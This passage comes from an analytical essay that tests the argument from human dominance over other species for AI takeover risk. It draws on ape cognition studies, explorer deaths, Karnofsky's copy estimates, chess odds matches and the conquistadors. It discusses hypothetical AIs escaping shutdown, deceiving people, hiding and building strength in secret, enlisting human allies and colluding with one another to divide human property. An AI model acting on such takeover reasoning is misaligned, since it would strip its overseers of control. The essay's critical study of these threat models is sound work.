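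The children were not ahead by about the same margin on both kinds of task, though they should have been if humans simply had more general intelligence.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% correct | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |

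Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills appear early and later lead to other cognitive skills. They also mention the possibility that humans are instead especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did somewhat better than the apes on several physical tasks that involved inferring a cause.

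The subjects' ages make the result harder to apply to the first premise. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on physical problems too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute the adults' lead mainly to culture, and say that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. But brain growth might also explain part of the lead, and it would be unethical to test this by raising children without culture.

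It's also unclear how well the tasks measure general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens, whose brains are tiny by comparison. If a raven can equal a chimpanzee on such tests, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. Social skills also don't bring power by themselves. Dogs live under human control even though, as Herrmann and colleagues note, they outperform chimpanzees on social tasks.

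In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested whether groups of animals and groups of children could build on earlier discoveries. They made a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Pushing a door aside released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got stickers that were larger and more attractive at each stage.

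Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, each had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and four more reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the last stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, who worked in small groups for two and a half hours, 15 reached the last stage. The children told each other what to do 23 times and gave away stickers 215 times, while the researchers saw no teaching or voluntary gifts among the animals. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what others did. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and a willingness to help.

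A later experiment weakens that conclusion. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues gave the same box to another 35 children, one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the last stage alone, which was not significantly fewer than the 15 who had done so in groups. Being in a group helped more at the beginning: 19 of the lone children never completed the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups. So social support was useful but not necessary for this puzzle.

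The control experiment favours the intelligence explanation when compared with the chimpanzee results. About a quarter of children working alone solved the problem within 20 minutes, while 32 of 33 chimpanzees failed despite having 30 hours and each other's company. The comparison isn't clean, because the children had already absorbed a good deal of culture. They had grown up among doors, buttons and dials, and they could understand what the experimenter told them about the prizes.

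Chimpanzees can also learn skills from others that they fail to invent themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied two groups, 66 chimpanzees altogether, that had failed to operate a puzzle box during three months with all the necessary materials. They then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others picked up the skill. The primatologist Victoria Horner had already said of the 2012 experiment, in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that humans are much better at cumulative culture but that the data don't show it to be "totally absent in chimpanzees". Humans and chimpanzees may therefore differ only in degree in their ability to learn from others, though the results of that learning are enormously larger in humans.

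### Explorers who died where others lived well

Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, uses lost European explorers to examine what capable adults can do with intelligence alone, which experiments with toddlers reveal little about. Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1860–61 and became trapped along Cooper's Creek on the way back. They couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves, so they lived for a while on fish that local people gave them and on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be made into a kind of flour. They had watched local people prepare nardoo but apparently left out steps that made it safe, and both men wasted away and died despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King joined the local people and survived.

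Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the North-West Passage, and everyone on it died. It carried food for years, fuel, desalinators and a well-stocked library, according to a 2018 review of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* on the economist John Kay's website. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR points out that the men were mostly young and healthy and had no children or old people to support. Yet in three years they didn't learn to live as Inuit families had for generations, by hunting seals, finding fresh water, and building snow houses heated with seal-oil lamps.

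These cases count against the idea that a clever agent with a strong enough motive will find a solution. The explorers had the strongest motive there is, and they were no less intelligent than the local people, who could show them that a solution existed. A defender of the argument from human dominance can reply that a superintelligence would have noticed what the explorers missed. The defender may be right, but is then relying on a level of intelligence that has never been tried, and can no longer cite ordinary human cleverness as proof.

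Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* says that such explorers usually starved, but Henrich's cases were selected from disasters, and other expeditions did better. Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, compares Franklin with John Ross, who spent four winters in the same part of the Arctic from 1829 to 1833 and brought nearly all his men home. Inuit neighbours traded food and clothing with Ross's men. This fits the culture explanation well, since nobody supposes Ross's crew was cleverer. But Ross also had only about two dozen men, while Franklin had 129, and even skilled hunters would have struggled to feed that many in such poor country.

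The explorers also had a culture of their own, which produced the ships that took them there. Their deaths show that, over a few years, intelligence is a poor substitute for the right knowledge, but they don't show what intelligence contributed over the thousands of years it took the ancestors of the Inuit to work out how to live on the ice.

### Large brains and a long wait

Skulls with room for a brain about the size of ours date back some 300,000 years. Boyd and colleagues date the expansion of humans across the globe to the last 60,000 years, farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and factories came later still. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Henrich and colleagues write that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms with limited mental abilities and no cultural learning. For most of the time that people have had large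 brains, an observer could have taken them for one fairly successful animal among many.

A trait that stayed roughly constant can't by itself explain a change that came much later. Defenders of the intelligence explanation can point out that brain shape went on changing long after brain size reached its modern range, so early humans may not have thought quite as people do now. That might help explain the expansion of 60,000 years ago, but it doesn't explain the difference between a Stone Age hunter and a nuclear engineer, because no known change in the brain separates them.

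Neanderthals pose a similar problem. Their brains were at least as large as those of people today, they used fire and hunted big animals with spears, and they vanished about 40,000 years ago as modern humans spread through Europe and Asia. This is hard to explain if brain size is a good guide to intelligence and intelligence decides which group survives. Researchers now usually combine several causes, and nearly all of their accounts include small population size. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and their DNA shows a good deal of inbreeding. The climate was unstable, and modern humans competed with them for food. Modern humans also had children with them, so most people outside Africa still carry 1 or 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, and some Neanderthal groups may have disappeared partly because they were absorbed into modern human populations. Lower intelligence remains a possible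 cause, since brains of the same size can work differently, but the fossils don't establish it.

Population size matters if culture explains human dominance. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that inventions come mainly from whole societies whose members learn from one another, rather than from a talented few. Inquirer's *Our collective brain* concludes that a larger and better connected group will produce more and fancier tools, even if its members are individually less inventive.

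Its historical example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had one of the simplest sets of tools on record. Older sites contain bone tools and fish remains that later sites lack. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the island held too few people to keep difficult skills alive, and he gave the idea a mathematical form:

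$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

- $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next.
- $\alpha$ measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert she copies, so it is larger for harder skills.
- $\beta$ measures how much learners vary, including the occasional one who surpasses the expert.
- $N$ is the number of learners, all of whom copy the best person in the previous generation.

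Skill declines when $\alpha$ is large compared with $\beta$ and $N$ is small, because a small group rarely includes a lucky learner who improves on the expert. If $\alpha$ is 7 times $\beta$, about 600 learners can maintain the skill. If it is 9 times $\beta$, the group needs about 4,500, close to common estimates of Tasmania's whole population. With these illustrative figures, the island would have kept its easy skills and gradually lost its hard ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

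Archaeologists dispute this account of Tasmania. Some think Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and other sources provided more food for the effort, in which case stopping would have been a sensible choice. Comparisons of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often found that a harsh climate predicts elaborate tools better than population does. The model also assumes that every learner can identify and copy the single best expert. Tasmania therefore illustrates how population could affect technology, but the case is too uncertain for the argument to rely on it heavily.

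### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, uses the culture explanation to object to the usual case for AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she writes that the case assumes a machine that surpasses one person's mental capacity also surpasses what gives humans their power. She disagrees, arguing that people are powerful largely because they share small discoveries and save them up.

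She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob can also coordinate better with other people, through banks and instant messages, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of tribes.

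Grace also doubts that intelligence brings large advantages among people who share the same stock of knowledge, since geniuses today live much like everyone else. The Swedish records likewise show that the people at the top are only moderately cleverer than average. Grace writes that human-level intelligence alone gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes," so a machine with nothing else would be in Alice's position.

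An AI twice as smart as any person would not have technology twice as good. It could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses. Grace thinks people who expect otherwise are confusing one human with a human society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Anyone who expects a single, slightly superhuman system to produce better weapons than such a project is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand."

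She allows an exception for work in which the best individual sets the limit. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, humanity can't solve it, and an AI only a little better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity. Scientific discovery probably involves more such problems than factory work, so the exception could matter a great deal.

Finally, Grace argues that what people get from society depends on having a job, legal rights and others who listen to them, and that humans may not grant these to an AI. If companies own AI systems and sell their work, the companies get the income. Grace limits her conclusion to AI systems with around human-level ability, which she doesn't expect to destroy the world immediately or to amass power as easily as people imagine. She also concedes that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating.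 If so, she says, they may be in an even better position to compete than the simple story about individual intelligence suggests.

### Does culture rescue the premise or replace it?

One reply to Grace is that culture depends on cognitive abilities. Robert Boyd, a leading defender of the culture explanation, says in ASU News' *Being human* that learning from each other requires mental tools "that humans have and other animals don't seem to have." The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people and still hadn't acquired human culture. Some difference between ape and human minds must help explain this, even if the apes' lack of speech and formal teaching is also part of the reason.

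The reply is sound, and it shows that the first premise combines two questions. One is why humans came to dominate when chimpanzees didn't, and a difference in mental ability is surely part of the answer. The other is why humans dominate more now than they did 100,000 years ago, and the answer is accumulated knowledge and larger, better connected populations. Bostrom's account, which includes intelligence and culture, answers both.

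Cooperation may have come before human intelligence and helped produce it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that early foragers lived in mobile camps, cooperated with people outside their families and belonged to wide social networks, and that abilities such as accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to that life. For AI, the order matters less than the kind of ability. Humans stood out for their skill at learning from others as well as at solving problems alone, so a machine would need both skills to surpass humans in the way that made them dominant.

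AI systems have an obvious advantage in learning from others, because companies train them on much of what humanity has written. Such a system would be like Alice with a very large library. But Franklin's library didn't contain what he needed. Grace makes the related point that people also inherit knowledge through habits, customs and objects. The owner of a factory, for example, uses the work of those who designed it, even if nobody wrote all of it down. Still, even an incomplete written record removes most of the handicap that a Stone Age genius faced.

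AI systems can also share what they learn more completely than people can. A human expert has to teach each apprentice, who usually falls short. An engineer can duplicate a trained model exactly, so in Henrich's equation $\alpha$ would be zero. But because perfect copies don't differ, $\beta$ would be zero too, and copying alone would improve nothing. To improve, the copies would have to gain different experience or explore different ideas, and then combine the results. They would also share any blind spot they started with. And what one copy learns on a task reaches the others only if it writes the lesson down for them or somebody trains them on it.

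In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies there might be of the first AI able to do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. He supposed that this AI arrives around 2036. He adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed to create and run such a system. He assumed that training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ FLOP per second.

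$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky notes that "several hundred million" copies would outnumber the employees of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They would equal roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number could reach billions.

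The number of copies depends on how much computing power training takes relative to running each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If only that figure were ten times higher, the number would fall to about 30 million, but he notes that using her central figures throughout would raise it, because the training figure would increase by more. A system that must compute for a long time before each answer would need more computing power to run, so there would be fewer copies. The calculation also assumes that the hardware runs copies as efficiently as it trains them. The total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction and still be large compared with any existing research organisation.

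It also answers Grace's factor of a hundred thousand, since 300 million workers could staff three thousand Manhattan Projects, at least for the work that people can do at a computer. Grace's objection applies to a small number of superhuman systems, and she accepts that a set of AI systems more capable than a large number of people could make great progress.

But this defence changes the first premise. Karnofsky says the danger doesn't require superintelligence, and the copies he describes are no smarter than skilled people. Instead of claiming that humans dominate because each human is more intelligent than a gorilla, the argument now claims that they dominate because very many of them pool knowledge and act together, and that AI could do the same on a larger scale or more effectively. The evidence from explorers and from the long delay before humans became dominant supports the new premise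 much better than the old one.

The new premise is also harder to establish, because it requires the copies to coordinate. Large numbers are not enough, since insects far outnumber humans but do not dominate them. Karnofsky assumes coordination by asking the reader to imagine that humans consistently build systems that work together to overthrow them. Identical copies might cooperate more easily than people do, but human history provides no evidence for this claim about future machines.

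The copies would also run on other people's computers. Karnofsky considers the objection that humans could unplug the servers and replies that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". He describes several ways they might do this, but his reply still relies on the "finds a way" premise, now applied to a population.

A population of superintelligent copies would combine greater intelligence with greater numbers, making it more formidable than either Alice or an army of remote workers. Human history can't show how much more formidable, because nearly all the measurable growth in human power took place while individual brains stayed about the same. That growth provides a lot of evidence about the effects of sharing knowledge but very little about the effects of a large increase in individual intelligence.

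## Does the comparison with other species carry over to AI?

In an argument from analogy, we draw a conclusion about a new case from a familiar case that resembles it. For example, if mice recover from an infection after taking a drug, we might conclude that the drug will probably cure people with the same infection. But the inference fails if the mice recovered for some other reason, or if the human liver breaks the drug down before it can work. For an analogy to hold, the feature that the two cases share must have caused the outcome in the familiar case, and no difference between the cases can cancel its effect.

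The argument from human dominance compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to people's advantage over gorillas. Greater intelligence explains human dominance only if intelligence includes skill at learning from others, which let people accumulate the knowledge that made them powerful. A superintelligence would presumably have that skill too. But people would build the superintelligence, would own almost everything when it arrived, and could ask other AI systems for help. Any of these differences from the gorilla case might cancel its advantage.

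### A boundary that people have already crossed

Intelligence seems to have brought dominance over other species only once. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill and eat them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by a threshold, comparing minds to nuclear chain reactions in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, part of their book's online supplement. If each neutron in a reaction produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 13 per cent of its starting size after a hundred generations. If each produces 1.02, it grows sevenfold and keeps growing. Chimpanzee and human brains are also similar, but humans crossed some threshold that let them build a technological civilisation.

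Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a similar boundary separates today's AI systems from systems that could develop a variety of technologies of their own. An AI that crossed this boundary would surpass other AI systems, but it would only have gained an ability that people already have. To surpass people as people surpass chimpanzees, it would have to cross a further boundary, and nobody has seen an example of one.

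They add that their argument doesn't need a sharp gap of this kind. Without one, the AI's superiority would have to come from faster or better thinking, or from the number of its copies. These might well be enough, but the history of gorillas is poor evidence that they are, because gorillas lost to a species that could do things gorillas couldn't do at all.

### Rats, germs and emus

Human control over other species is also less complete than the argument suggests. In November 1932 the Australian government sent a few soldiers with two machine guns against some 20,000 emus that were eating wheat in Western Australia. The birds scattered when the shooting began and outran a truck carrying one of the guns. When the soldiers withdrew in December, their commander claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds.

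Australia made little effort to kill emus in the 1932 Emu War, though people often describe it as birds defeating an army. A bounty scheme two years later led to more than 57,000 claims in six months. The separate emu populations of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out in the nineteenth century, within decades of European settlement. People have also eliminated rats from the island of South Georgia, where helicopters dropped poisoned bait between 2011 and 2015. City rats survive largely because nobody will spread that much poison in streets full of children and pets.

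Germs are a harder case, because people have put enormous effort into getting rid of some of them. They eradicated smallpox, but tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs can cure most cases. The bacterium can lie dormant in the body for years, and it evolves resistance to the drugs. Extra effort doesn't quickly overcome these obstacles, but they protect creatures that are tiny, numerous and quick to reproduce. People are numerous and live almost everywhere, but they are also large, breed slowly and need farms and clean water, so they lack most of the traits that protect germs and are closer to gorillas in this respect.

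Some species survive because they are useful to a stronger one. Bees, an example from *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, live alongside humans to the benefit of both despite the difference in power, though beekeepers still decide where the hives go.

These species survive alongside humans but have no say in decisions such as whether the land around emus is used to grow wheat or how a city with rats is run. Their survival is a reason to doubt that a more intelligent AI could easily exterminate people, but it is much weaker evidence that people could stay in charge.

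### Gorillas did not train the first humans

AI developers can choose what a system learns and examine it before releasing it, whereas gorillas had no such control over early humans. Developers can also run the same test thousands of times, discard a system they dislike, and limit what a system can access before any conflict begins. This is what Bostrom meant when he said that people get to make the first move.

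Developers choose how to train an AI, but they can't make whatever kind of mind they like, and they have to find out afterwards what the training produced. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted in Understanding AI, write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it." A training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output improves, and nobody needs to understand what those numbers have come to represent.

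Testing their safeguards gives people advantages over an AI. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an online post mainly about chess, quotes several of these advantages from an essay in favour of "AI control", which means getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to escape. A team of testers can play the part of the AI and attack the safeguards repeatedly, learning from each failure. The AI itself knows less about the safeguards, has little chance to practise, and ends up in a worse position if people catch it trying. The essay makes this claim for early useful systems but explicitly not for arbitrarily powerful ones, so the advantage will probably shrink as AI improves.

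The chess post's author expects developers to waste their chance to keep control. He argues that if an AI can't yet do the research they want, they will keep making it more capable and giving it more access to tools, despite growing signs that it could escape. If this forecast about human choices is right, people could lose control even though they had the means to keep it, which gorillas never had.

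### Chess with missing pieces

Governments and companies also hold the weapons, money, land and factories, and Lee argues that an AI trying to take over would start far behind them. By contrast, gorillas had strength and a forest, but could not use either to hire help or make better weapons.

The usual answer to this objection is a comparison with chess, where a beginner can predict losing to a strong engine without predicting its moves. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, concludes that there is no point in discussing the details of a war with a superintelligence: "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent" (quoted by titotal in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*).

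The prediction about chess is a good one, but it rests on a long record of games. Lee objects that those games are a poor model of the world because the rules are simple, both players see the whole board, and they start with equal forces. Chess players can remove the last condition by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without some of her pieces. The results show how much missing material greater skill can make up for.

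Chess ratings convert a difference in skill into an expected score:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R)/400}}$$

Here $R$ is the player's rating and $E$ is the share of the points she can expect, with a draw counting as half a point. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91 per cent. A master has a rating of about 2,200 and the world's best player about 2,850. The amateur blogger titotal had a rating of around 1,100, and the engine Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3,549. With equal pieces, the formula gives the blogger about one chance in 1.3 million.

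The chess engine Stockfish won only one game in ten against the blogger titotal when it played without its queen, and about half when it played without two bishops. Without a rook, which is usually shut in a corner until late in the game, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win. titotal succeeded by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. In the usual points system, a player facing an engine without a queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. If all the bishops and knights are exchanged, the balance becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent. titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome.

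But Stockfish normally plays from an equal position. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing, using networks that imitate human players as training opponents. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, reports matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Later results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

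| What the engine gave up | Human side | Time for each human | Score (engine first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players, from strong amateurs to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
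| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

The 2026 challenge offered $300 to the first titled player to score better than even over 30 games. Xiong was the only player to succeed, though several other grandmasters tried.

These results surprised lifelong chess players. For decades it had seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game, and Nakamura had expected the rook to matter more than it did. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the rook-odds engine with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. If experts can misjudge how far skill makes up for missing pieces in a game with fixed rules, nobody should be confident about how far intelligence makes up for a disadvantage in armies and money.

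The value of skill also depends heavily on how much time the players have. In fast games against players in the world's top 50, the rook-odds engine performed at a rating of 2,909. In the slow games in Jerusalem it performed at 2,321, and the Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference of nearly 600 points to the time the humans had to think. The pattern is the same at knight odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought that Nakamura would be about level with the engine if he had ten minutes, plus five seconds a move. In a slow match, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led it 4–3 with a game to play, according to a post quoted by Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. An AI that thought much faster than people would make a conflict more like a fast game, except where its plans had to wait for physical events.

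People can still beat the engine when its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, but after about nine attempts he beat the engine when it started without its bishops and knights. The post's author suspects that the overall statistics make the engine look stronger than it is, because people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested.

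Even a perfect measurement of how far skill makes up for missing pieces in chess would be hard to apply to AI. A chess player who is short of pieces can't hide or recruit allies, and can gain a new piece only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that a clever agent with few resources would hide, look for allies or build up its strength in secret instead of starting a war it was likely to lose. Another reader objects that people might not learn there was a contest until it was over, since spotting deception also depends on intelligence.

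However, an AI could face a far greater disadvantage than playing chess without a queen. If people discovered it early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on humans for electricity. The odds engines had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and losing had no consequences for them. An AI attempting a takeover would have few chances to practise against its real opponent. Unlike a chess player, people could also respond to a failed attempt by switching the AI off.

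### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

War between humans allows secrecy and alliances, which chess does not. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo offers three conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. He warns that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he thinks they make takeover by a small force less implausible.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took its emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, fled the capital with heavy losses, and came back in 1521 to capture it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to meet its emperor in peace, kidnapped him at the meeting, and then ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about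 a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized a string of major trading ports in the Indian Ocean from states that also had gunpowder.

Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better. He suggests they would have lacked the diplomatic and strategic skill that the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. He infers that a moderate advantage in cunning and software might be enough for an AI to take over, and that it wouldn't need miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

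Readers quickly objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the resulting war over the succession had only just ended. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had taken over the resistance. Kokotajlo replied that disease had struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, that it mattered mostly by spreading chaos, and that Albuquerque had no such help. This reply has some merit, since a few hundred soldiers would still have been hopelessly outnumbered if nine tenths of the population had died. But losing most of its commanders weakens an army even when it still has many soldiers, and most of the Spaniards, unlike the people around them, had already had the disease.

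Albuquerque is a weaker example than Kokotajlo suggests. Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to his rivals. Holding a port with help from the sea is also much easier than governing a country.

Another problem is that much of the evidence that Spanish cunning explains the conquest comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquistadors left letters and memoirs that present their violence as a just war and treat the native people as childlike. Cortés wrote to his king to justify an expedition that had broken the law, so he had good reason to exaggerate his foresight.

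Historians of Mexico now often describe the fall of the Aztec capital as a war among Mesoamerican states in which the Spaniards were one party. According to Kokotajlo's essay, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the final assault, so his own men made up roughly 1 per cent of the army. Conquest also took longer than it does in popular stories. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 and the last independent Maya kingdom in 1697.

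At least two large conquistador expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, led more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539. He died there, and about half of his men never returned. These expeditions had much the same equipment and experience as the successful ones, but they found no single empire with a ruler to capture and many resentful subjects ready to join them.

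In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history, Kokotajlo said his overall opinion had not changed. His claim that a small force can sometimes conquer a large country holds despite these objections. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the conquests provide little evidence that greater intelligence leads to control. If anything, they support the critics who say that power depends on weapons, immunity and political circumstances.

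The need for allies supports both sides of the argument. It counts against the idea that an AI could defeat humanity by itself, because even the most successful conquerors relied on local people for nearly all their fighting and would have lost without them. But it also suggests how an AI could act without soldiers or a body. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had their own good reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and they didn't have to want Spanish rule to bring it about. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that become the real rulers by the end.

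On balance, the precedent strengthens the case for fearing a takeover, because people today are at least as divided as the peoples of Mexico were. But an AI would have to give its allies something they wanted, as Cortés did. He brought horses, steel and a plausible promise of victory, and the Tlaxcalans fought him before they decided he was worth joining. An AI would also be vulnerable for as long as its allies could still change sides.

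### Advice from the second-best AI

People may have several competing AI systems to advise them, whereas gorillas had no second species of human to advise them. Lee thinks this also weakens the chess comparison. Anyone playing a chess engine can avoid humiliation by running a copy of it and playing the copy's moves, which should win about half the time. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within months. People could also copy a leading system and train the copies to behave differently. He therefore asks whether the best AI would become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

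Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the second-best AI would be close enough. They point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each more or less alone when they appeared, though others soon caught up. Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on what an AI could do in that time. The first company with a useful chatbot gained customers but not control over its competitors.

They also doubt that other AI systems would side with humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, suggests that several superintelligences might agree to respect one another's property and divide up everyone else's. An AI could rob people without looking untrustworthy to the other AIs, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AI systems might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all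 trusted. Humans couldn't take part in such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Lee's proposal needs only one capable AI that stays loyal to humans, but the chance of having one depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose there are four systems, and each has an even chance of being loyal. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one is loyal is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent. If the same training method makes them all loyal or all disloyal, the chance is only 50 per cent. The leading companies use similar methods, so the real chance is probably somewhere in between. People would also have to know which system to believe, and a disloyal system would claim to be loyal.

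The conquests offer some support for Yudkowsky and Soares. The conquistadors fought each other constantly, and Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played them off against one another and won. But rivalry between stronger powers sometimes protects a weaker one. Siam stayed independent while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because each preferred a buffer to a shared border, though Siam had to give up a lot of territory.

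Thompson (2025) generalizes this idea with an economic model of a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has a reason not to take everything from them. Even an AI without rivals would gain more by letting people keep producing than by ruining them, so it would behave like a rational autocrat. This reasoning assumes that human output is worth something to the AI. People might live fairly well under such an autocrat, but they would still have lost control, so this is an argument against extinction more than against takeover.

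Yudkowsky and Soares also make a prediction that doesn't depend on how the AIs would bargain. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey the mice's decisions. Anyone could predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though nobody could say on which day the arrangement would collapse. The reasoning is the same as in the chess argument, except that chess players start with equal pieces.

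The example works because mice can't understand a law, notice that someone has broken it, or enforce it. A frail billionaire couldn't defend his fortune by force either, but he has keyholder power because other people enforce his rights. Humans would be like the billionaire if AI systems that remained loyal enforced the rules, and like the mice if none did. Lee is hopeful partly because he expects several AI systems of similar ability. But he says that if one of them really could "crack the secrets of DNA" in a week, he might find it plausible that it would get far enough ahead to outsmart everyone.

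## How far thinking can replace experiment

An AI that mastered DNA within a week would have to do so mostly by reasoning, because biologists can need that long just to copy one gene and put it into a living cell. The "finds a way" premise often relies on an AI being able to reason instead of experimenting. A superintelligence that could work out a decisive weapon or plan from what people already know would need few resources at the start, and nobody would see it practising. Long series of experiments would require laboratories, supplies and time, and would give people more chances to notice.

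### Physics from a falling apple

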